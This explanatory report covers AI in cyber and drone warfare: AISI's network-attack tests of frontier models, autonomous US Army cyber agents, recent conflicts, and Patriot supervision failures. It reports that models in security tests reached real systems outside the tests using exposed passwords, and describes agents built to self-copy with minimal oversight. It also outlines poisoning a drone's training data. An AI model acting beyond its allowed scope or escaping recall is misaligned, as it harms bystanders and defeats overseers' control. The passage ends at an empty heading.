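Later models need less help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how far models get when attacking simulated company networks. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, solved a software puzzle in 10 minutes 22 seconds, according to Digital Today. A human expert would need about 12 hours, so the model was about 70 times faster, though on one task that suited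 it.

On 1 December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results on a much harder network. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and left no deliberate way in. The models received a goal, control of the research division's computers, and no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

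| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which the institute had not observed on its earlier networks.

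*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes test conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The computers ran automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice and respond to an intrusion. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

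That mistake probably made the runs shorter than they should have been. The lack of a security team matters more, because fifteen hours is a long time to move around a network unnoticed. A competent team that spotted the intruder in the second hour would have had about 13 hours to remove it. The test therefore shows that AI can get through good static defences on its own, but not how often it would succeed against people actively defending the network.

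Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a clearer limit. In tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none in the top category, "Elite". Still, the British results support OpenAI's own judgment that both models have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

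AI models are also getting better at cyber tasks quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier was 8 months. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, so the trend measures how difficult the tasks are, not how quickly the AI finishes them.

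Ten years after Walker's remark, a complete break-in by one of the best models takes hours, and only some of the steps take minutes. The change in price may matter more. At $168 per attack, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy at the same time would cost $168,000. Each attack would still take about 15 hours, but the defenders would need 1,000 teams, all alert that day.

### What the American armed forces want

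Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, wants the armed forces to adopt AI before their rivals do. She told the House Armed Services Committee in April that those who adopt AI first will gain an advantage over "fast followers" (*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, 2026). She proposed automating lower-risk work and keeping people for specialised tasks.

Speaking about defence in July, Katherine Sutton was blunter: "We must transition to operating from human speed to machine speed" (*Remarks of Katherine Sutton*, 2026). She said it was no longer acceptable for an operator to spend hours or days working out what an alert meant. She also said the department was still considering how an autonomous defence could work reliably without creating new risks inside the network it protects.

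Nine years earlier, DARPA had planned to send autonomous agents, software that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, into other people's networks. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (Keromytis, 2017), a briefing for possible contractors, described agents that would enter bystanders' hijacked computers around the world and disable the software through which criminals or hostile states controlled them. DARPA wanted to identify devices across 80% of the internet's addresses by the last phase, and to have mathematical proof that 95% of the agents' code was correct. It left legal authority to whichever organisation eventually used the agents.

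The Army's current project is more aggressive. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 19 October 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a plan for agents that would find their own way through an enemy's networks and "neutralize" targets there. The project focuses mainly on offensive missions, according to a document written for companies and obtained by Biddle. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently.

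Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a web page saying that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent on such a system, like a drone that has lost its radio link, may have no way to get its operator's permission. It would then need to act alone even if it were slow.

In one of the Army's examples, the software also copies itself from a laptop to other nearby devices. An agent that cannot receive messages is hard to recall, and an unknown number of copies would be harder.

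Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the organisers chose one on 8 October. According to slides from June, a prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. Since the contract had still not been written in October, the Army has probably missed that date.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". He pointed out that AI systems have already attacked computers that were not their targets. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) supports this, reporting that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

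Army Cyber Command, which is behind ECHOTRIBBLE, describes its current work more cautiously. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a board decides which of those tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) adds that the AI teams check in with a human team every day.

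Both accounts can be true, since Eubank was describing current practice and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe a tool the Army wants. But Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent checked once a day would do three months of an officer's work between checks. A reviewer could read a summary and examine a few samples, but retracing the reasoning would use up most of the time saved.

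### Patches that nobody installs

A patch that a machine writes in 45 minutes does little for defenders until someone installs it. A hospital has to check that the patch will not disable its scanners, and a factory may have to wait for a planned shutdown. DARPA's 2017 briefing cited a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 99.9% of the flaws attackers exploited had been public for more than a year. People were already finding flaws faster than they repaired them, and AI widens the gap by finding more flaws for the same people to deal with.

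The developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 alone, according to a speech reported in Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

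Automating the installation would help, but defenders have more to lose from a mistake than attackers do. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a computer can move on to the next victim, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a company's payment system causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow.

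At that point software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. So far AI seems to be making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, mostly against organisations that had neglected basic security. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much.

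### Why states still take their time

Criminals can attack whichever systems are easiest to break into, but an armed force usually needs to affect a particular target at a particular time. It has to find out what the target does, who else depends on it and what will happen when it fails. Lawyers review the plan, and intelligence agencies may object because the attack would reveal access that they use for spying.

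In November 2016 US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State group's online media in an operation called Glowing Symphony. Planning had taken months, partly because officials disagreed about whether to warn the countries whose servers it would affect. General Paul Nakasone, who led the task force, later said he knew within the first hour that the operation was working.

Suppose such an operation takes 100 days: 60 for technical work and 40 for intelligence checks, legal review and approval. If AI does the technical work 60 times faster, the operation still takes 41 days. A government could shorten the other 40 days by giving commanders authority in advance, but that is a political choice about risk, not a result of better software.

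Speed also makes an intruder easier to notice. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 spying campaign because of its sustained activity. An intruder who wants to stay hidden for years will tell an AI agent to work more slowly than it can.

Planners also cannot be sure what a fast attack will do. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine. It copied itself around the world within hours and did roughly $10 billion of damage, including to companies in Russia. A state that wants a limited effect has good reason to hold back a tool that can spread like this, whether or not the tool uses AI.

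These delays do not protect a country whose enemy has already completed the slow stages of an attack. In April testimony, Sutton accused China of placing the means of disruption inside American infrastructure so that it could interfere with military logistics and delay deployments in a future conflict. An attacker who has done this has only the last stage left, which may take seconds. Defenders have their best chance to stop the attack in the months or years before it, while the intruder is waiting in their network. If they miss that chance, reacting faster on the day would make up little of the lost time.

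## Does combining the three shorten wars, or only single engagements?

Combining unmanned systems, AI and cyber operations can speed up the opening of a war, but there is little evidence that it shortens the war. The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. In its first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, by the Pentagon's count, while US hackers disrupted Iran's communications. More than nine months later, Iran and the United States were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz.

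### Blinding the defender

A cyber attack can blind a defender's sensors, or cut the links between them, just as drones or missiles arrive, as in Allen and Husain's story of the destroyer. Even a brief disruption can leave the defender much less time to respond. If intruders hide a drone from a ship's radar for 30 seconds, a crew that would have had 50 seconds to decide whether to shoot has only 20.

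Timing is the hard part, because the intruders have to be inside the right system before the drone takes off and know that their access still works that day. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, wants pilots to have a "blue button" that launches a cyber effect, just as they have a red one that fires a missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber, Electronic Warfare Key to Winning Future Fights, DARPA Official Says*. But McHenry said that the US armed forces could not test jamming and cyber attacks at a realistic scale, so they might be counting on effects that turn out weaker than expected. A missile strike leaves visible damage, but a pilot who presses the blue button may not find out whether it disabled an enemy radar until the aircraft is within range of the missiles that radar guides.

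### Planning for a dead link

The mere threat of a cut link gives designers a reason to make machines more autonomous. This is why some Ukrainian drones can finish their attacks without a radio signal, and the same reasoning applies to the software that protects a machine from hackers.

Kott and Stump (2019), writing for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, concluded that each vehicle or sensor on a battlefield needs its own defensive agent, which can delete or isolate suspicious software without human approval. In an ordinary network, each computer sends warnings to a central team, which finds and removes the malicious software remotely. On a battlefield, the enemy may jam those warnings, or a unit may keep radio silence to stay hidden, and the soldiers nearby probably lack both the skill and the time to do the job. Kott and Stump accepted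 that the agent might break the computer it protects, and argued that an army has to weigh this risk against the deaths an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

Adding autonomy to protect against jamming can take people out of the loop without making anything faster. Designers also have to decide on it years in advance, because nobody can add autonomy to a drone once its link has failed. An army can still require human permission whenever its machines have a connection. If it doesn't, they will operate without human control even when their radios work.

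### One flaw in every machine

Machines that run the same software share its flaws. Suppose an army has 100 drones, and each has a 10% chance of being disabled by hackers. The average loss is ten drones, whether or not their flaws are related. If the flaws are unrelated, the army will probably lose about ten, and its chance of losing all 100 is effectively zero. If all the drones have the same flaw because they share software, the army has a 10% chance of losing all of them at once and a 90% chance of losing none.

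When machines share software, one fault can disable many of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Sharing software also means that one good patch can protect every machine. A fleet with mixed software would limit the damage from any single flaw but give its owners many more flaws to repair.

DARPA tested one remedy in a project called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. The project's largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to Fisher, one computer on the helicopter originally ran both its camera software and the software that used secret keys to check whether orders came from the genuine ground station. The computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, did not reliably keep the programs apart, so attackers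 were able to overwrite the keys. A hostile ground station then took control of the helicopter.

Engineers rebuilt the software on seL4, a kernel with a mathematical proof, known as formal verification, that it keeps programs apart unless the designers deliberately connect them. Unlike testing, which tries only a sample of inputs, the proof covers every possible input, as long as the hardware behaves as the engineers assumed. After the change, an attacker who took over the camera software could no longer reach the keys. Skilled red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, failed to compromise the rebuilt helicopter.

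HACMS is strong evidence that engineers can prevent this kind of takeover, at least on one aircraft. But it doesn't protect against jamming or against an AI model that runs exactly as written and mistakes a bus for a tank.

DARPA's call for proposals for its later programme on attacks on AI systems, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), said that nobody had a well-developed way to test the military's AI against such attacks in realistic conditions. Laboratory studies often let the attacker see the model's internal settings and control its input perfectly. On a battlefield, a printed pattern meant to confuse a camera also has to work in bad light, through glare and from the changing angles of a moving vehicle. DARPA therefore treated the laboratory results as an upper limit on how well these attacks work, and did not know how close real attackers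 could come.

SABER's attackers would start without passwords, back doors or a copy of the model. DARPA planned two nine-month exercises. In one, the attackers would try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle heading to a destination. In the other, they would try to make small rotor-driven drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The attackers could alter the surroundings, interfere with sensors, break into computers, or combine these methods.

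One of DARPA's examples involves all three technologies. An intruder breaks into the database that engineers use to retrain a drone's vision model and alters the data so that the model performs badly in one kind of terrain but still does well on test ranges, where the army would look for faults. If the army then installs the retrained model on every drone, a single intrusion weakens them all. Such an attack could cripple a fleet on the first morning of a war, but preparing it would probably take months.

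### Modems on the first morning

The clearest public case of hackers cutting communications as an invasion began is Russia's attack on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian military. The attack came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine. Viasat found that the intruders had entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the system that manages customers' modems. They then ordered tens of thousands of modems across Europe to overwrite part of their memory, which left them useless. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

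The technical course of the attack is well documented, and one intrusion reached so many machines because they shared a management system. The attack's military value is much less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called it "a really huge loss in communications", but later said the effect on the armed forces had been smaller because they had other links. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022.

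The hackers disabled most of the modems within hours, though they never revealed how long they had prepared. Viasat eventually shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area after about five weeks, and the war was still going on four years later.

### Lights out in Caracas

On 3 January 2026 US forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a power cut. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) gave reasons to suspect that hackers caused it. The lights went out at once, without the flickering typical of Venezuela's ordinary blackouts, and only in areas where the operation took place. Engineers restored power at several substations within two hours, which would have been difficult if bombs had destroyed them.

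But Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, collected videos and photographs showing serious physical damage to at least three substations. Experts who studied them said the damage could explain the outages without any hacking. Venezuela's grid was already fragile. *Layered Ambiguity*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that most experts blamed a huge blackout in 2019 on poor maintenance, although Maduro's government called it American sabotage.

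Unnamed officials later told The New York Times that American hackers had cut the power, restored it within minutes and interfered with air defence radar, according to SecurityWeek. Some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying had no electricity for up to 36 hours. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* gave three days for the same outage, so at least one figure is wrong. The most likely explanation is that hackers switched off part of the grid and weapons damaged other parts. Nobody outside the government can yet tell how much the hacking contributed.

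The Pentagon said that planners and troops prepared for months and that the raid took a few hours. The wider confrontation was longer. In September 2025, four months before the raid, US forces began a series of strikes on boats they accused of carrying drugs.

### Four hours in Iran

General Caine gave an unusually open account of how the Iran war began (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). He said that planners had spent months, and in some cases years, working on the targets. Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers" and disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. More than 100 aircraft, including unmanned ones, then attacked in a single wave, and American forces had gained local air superiority about 57 hours into the operation.

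The decision to attack moved at human speed. President Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the main attack started nearly ten hours later, at 1:15 the next morning. That left people time to reconsider, although Trump's order, as Caine quoted it, included the words "No aborts."

Israel made the best-documented use of hacking, and used it mostly for spying. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarised Financial Times reporting, in which sources said that Israel could watch almost every traffic camera in Tehran. Israeli intelligence services combined this with access to phone networks to confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting senior officials at his compound. Hackers then disrupted phone service nearby so that nobody could warn his bodyguards, and Israel killed him. Israel had taken years to build this intelligence network,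 and the operation needed it for one morning.

Uren argued that hackers had a large advantage for only about four hours, until the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. More effective hacking could give a government more reason to order a shutdown. But CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* said it was unclear whether Iran, Israel or the United States had caused this one, which cut traffic to about 1% of its normal level. Caine said that cyber operations had continued throughout the first two days. The four-hour figure is therefore a rough guess. The Israeli sources gave a firmer reason to expect the advantage to fade. They said that the cameras and phones became less useful once bombs started to fall, because people abandoned their routines and went into bunkers.

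Breaking Defense (2026) noted in March that Caine did not explain what Cyber Command had done, but he said Iran had been left unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". That was at best partly true. By 1 March the United Arab Emirates alone had detected 165 ballistic missiles and 541 drones from Iran, according to defence ministry figures in Butterworth-Hayes (2026). It intercepted most of them, but 35 drones came down in the country. Iran had prepared for losing its leaders and communications by giving local units authority to act, so they could keep firing without orders from Tehran. Giving people this autonomy limits what an attacker can achieve by cutting communications.

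Both sides used one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) reported that American forces launched LUCAS, a cheap model copied from Iran's Shahed-136, on the first day. AI also reportedly helped the US military choose targets, according to Lawfare. It is difficult to say how much the drones or AI contributed to the pace of the opening attack, since the US had also spent a month moving ships, aircraft and munitions into the region.

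On 19 March Hegseth said that Iran's drone attacks on American forces had fallen by 90%. Yet a Western official cited by the Soufan Center (2026) said that in early April Iran could still launch 50 to 100 attack drones a day. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute, pointed out that Iran could move its launchers and rebuild its drone production more easily than other parts of its arsenal.

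Hegseth also promised a short war. "This is not endless," he said on the third day. On day 19 he again contrasted the war with those in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Hegseth Draws Distinction Between Epic Fury, Previous Conflicts* (2026). A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July. The memorandum expired in August without a permanent deal, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). On 4 December CBS News' *Live Updates* described more attacks on tankers, an American blockade that had turned back at least 163 vessels, and the destruction of a second Iranian mine-laying sea drone within a week.

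| Campaign | Preparation | Opening attack | Wider conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Unknown for the Viasat attack | Hours to disable the modems | More than four years |
| US raid in Venezuela | Months | A few hours | Four months from the first boat strikes to the raid |
| US and Israeli attack on Iran | Months to years | About two days to gain local air superiority | More than nine months |

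Cyber operations mattered most at the start of these campaigns. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* suggests this is because attackers can control conditions better then and gain more by disrupting the enemy's coordination. Later, they may have used up their best tools. CSIS noted that advanced destructive tools take months or longer to prepare, must fit a particular target, and lose value once defenders have seen them. When Iran wanted to retaliate, missiles and drones were quicker to use.

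Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* goes further and argues that cyber activity had no meaningful effect on the battlefield in the Russia–Ukraine, Israel–Hamas or Israel–Iran conflicts. That claim is reasonable for attacks that disrupt or destroy, but harder to defend if cyber activity includes spying, because hacked cameras helped Israel find and kill a head of state.

### Faster guns, slower armies

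In Ukraine, single engagements became much faster while the war dragged on. Ukrainian gunners use GIS Arta, software that assigns each target to a suitable gun nearby. Its users say it cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from about 20 minutes to about one. By February 2026, Ukrainian commanders attributed 60% to 70% of all hits on Russian targets to strike drones, according to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026).

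This speed helped slow the armies. A large armoured attack needs many vehicles in one place, and a drone operator who spots them can now bring them under fire within minutes. Both sides therefore spread out, dug in and moved forward in small groups. Each group might be found and hit quickly, but an army that advances a few soldiers at a time will take months to capture a town.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made a more general version of this argument in the *Foreign Affairs* essay "Back in the Trenches" (2023). He held that battlefield results depend less on new weapons than on how armies use them and protect themselves from them. Troops who hide, disperse and keep reserves well behind the front can survive very lethal weapons. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and advanced quickly. By the summer of 2023 the defences had changed much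 more than the weapons, and Ukraine gained very little when it attacked deep minefields and prepared positions in the south.

Biddle wrote the essay before drones caused most of the damage, so it may underestimate how much they have changed the fighting. But drones seem to have made movement harder for both armies, which does not help either one win quickly.

Adaptation also prolongs wars. When jammers began to stop radio-controlled drones, engineers built drones controlled by cable. When Russia sent large numbers of Shaheds, Ukraine built interceptor drones, some costing as little as $1,000. In February 2026, the interceptors brought down about 70% of the Shaheds they engaged. An advantage that lasts a few months can win a campaign, but the enemy spends those months developing a countermeasure.

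Production sets another limit. If an army uses weapons faster than it makes them, its stock will last for

days = stock / (daily use − daily production)

Suppose a country has 2,000 drones and makes 40 a day. If it launches 240 a day, it will run out after 10 days. At 60 a day the stock lasts 100 days, and at 40 or fewer it never runs out. Faster engagements can use up the stock sooner, but a government that is running low can launch fewer drones. Iran's attacks became much smaller, probably both because the US and Israel had destroyed many launchers and because Iran was saving what it had left.

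Defenders have the same problem. Israel's defences intercepted almost 90% of the 650 medium-range ballistic missiles that Iran launched at it, according to a May analysis in Breaking Defense (2026). But this seems to have used up a larger share of America's available interceptors than of Iran's missiles. By August the war was draining US military stocks, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026). Replacing an interceptor takes months or years, even if a computer can choose its target in milliseconds.

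Terrain can favour a long war too. Tankers leaving the Persian Gulf must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which is about 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest and has Iran on one side. Iran can threaten them with a few drones, mines or missiles, even without an intact air force.

Wars end when governments stop fighting, and computers have little influence on that decision. In early December, Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Trump argued that the blockade was working so well that the US needed neither a deal nor more strikes. While both governments believe they gain by waiting, making a drone strike ten seconds faster will not end the war sooner.

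### When a fast start is enough

A fast opening attack can still decide a conflict if the goal is limited and the loser cannot or will not fight on. One of Fisher's slides about cyber attacks on infrastructure reads, "We may lose before day one". If hackers stop an army from moving its troops for two weeks, and the enemy needs only one week to seize an island, the long war in which production and adaptation would matter may never happen. The defender's government would have to start that war itself to take the island back.

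Neither a fast opening strike nor a short war requires AI. On 5 June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force within about three hours, largely on the ground, and Israel won the war in six days.

Attackers removed the leaders of both Venezuela and Iran within hours, so the speed of the attack does not explain why one conflict ended and the other continued. In Venezuela, Maduro's vice-president took over and the government did not go to war over the raid. In Iran, Khamenei's son succeeded him and the country kept fighting. Iran had thousands of missiles and drones, local units with authority to use them, and a strait it could close.

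A quick victory may be only one round of a longer conflict. Egypt and Israel were exchanging fire again within weeks of the 1967 war and fought another full-scale war in 1973. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, which the US joined, lasted twelve days, but the same countries were fighting again eight months later.

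## How well do people supervise machines that act faster than they do?

People are bad at watching a reliable machine for rare failures, and when the machine is fast, they have little time to correct a failure they notice late. They do better when they give machines a plan and correct it occasionally. The best-documented failures come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect information from their computers.

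A supervisor needs enough time, information that the machine has not filtered, an understanding of where the machine tends to fail, and a working stop command. Plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had about four minutes from first seeing the aircraft on radar to deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

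Ding (2024), who studied four cases of American military software, including the Vincennes, blames the display for part of this. It showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during a fight. An engineer had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding an indicator that would show this. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, and reassigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received information about a plane that really was descending.

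Operators need unfiltered information to check the software's output. If software has labelled a dot on a screen as hostile, they can catch a mistake only with evidence from another source, such as a flight schedule or a call to an air controller. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* makes a related case for keeping up skills such as navigating without a computer, since people who have them are more likely to notice when the automation is failing.

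An attempt to stop a machine can fail because people do not know which of them controls it. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's steering system was in a backup mode that let several stations take control, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

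In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were flying back from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened to the second one:

1. The Tornado began its descent towards the base. A Patriot battery on the ground was tracking it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
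2. The crew, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. Their equipment sent out the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The Tornado did not answer.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered, had probably lost power without warning the pilot. The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

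The crew could have made a better decision in the minute they had. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had not focused on recognising false alarms.

### The Hornet near Karbala

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

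After the Tornado shootdown, commanders also tried to put a person back into the decision to fire. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a report for the think tank CNAS, they left the software in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready". John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

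On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were heading back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to a US Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile too and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made everyone more confident in the others. The command centre ordered a launch, which killed the Hornet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

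Hawley gives a different and more troubling account of the order. The officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders had added ten days earlier led to the launch.

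Hawley also says the radar showed a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, not a missile. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and locked on to the Hornet instead. Ding explains that Patriot radars close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. In that case the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, because the same interference could have caused both. None of the three groups of people who agreed with one another had evidence from outside the system.

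### What the inquiries blamed

US investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and pointed to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules were part of the problem. It also criticised the training, the missing codes, the aircraft's route and the classification criteria. Those criteria were very broad because the Army had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when it could have based them on what Iraq was known to have.

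The inquiries into the loss of the Hornet differed on whether to discipline the people involved. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed all three incidents and found three general shortfalls: equipment for identifying friendly forces that had already performed poorly in training, weak links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the war. Patriot's automation would have been right for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

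Those numbers make even very accurate software hazardous. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles, but also mistakes a small share of friendly flights for missiles:

| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Chance that an alarm is a real missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | 96% |

In the middle row, the software correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly flights, yet nearly a third of its alarms are for friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong less than once in 200 alarms. So how far a crew should trust the same software depends on how many real missiles there are, which the crew has to learn from another source. In 2003, there were actually nine engagements of real missiles and two of friendly aircraft.

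The Defense Science Board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine attempted interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and no Iraqi missile that Patriot was supposed to stop caused any harm. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

Hawley and Ding both trace the failures to problems that began long before the crews went to war. Testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught operators about it. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode. Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software, because the contractor settles the design early and operators get to try the system only when it is too late to change much. This explains the known identification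 faults well, but it is a weaker explanation for the ghost track, which Ding accepts was harder to foresee.

Better training alone might not have saved either aircraft, because operators had so little time to overrule the classification and so little information to go on. But it would have helped them understand what "ready" meant. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the console.

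The Army has since added more oversight of decisions to fire, and teaches crews to question the software's classifications. According to Hawley, similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. They also happen on warships. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, though nobody died. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

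### Why people accept wrong answers

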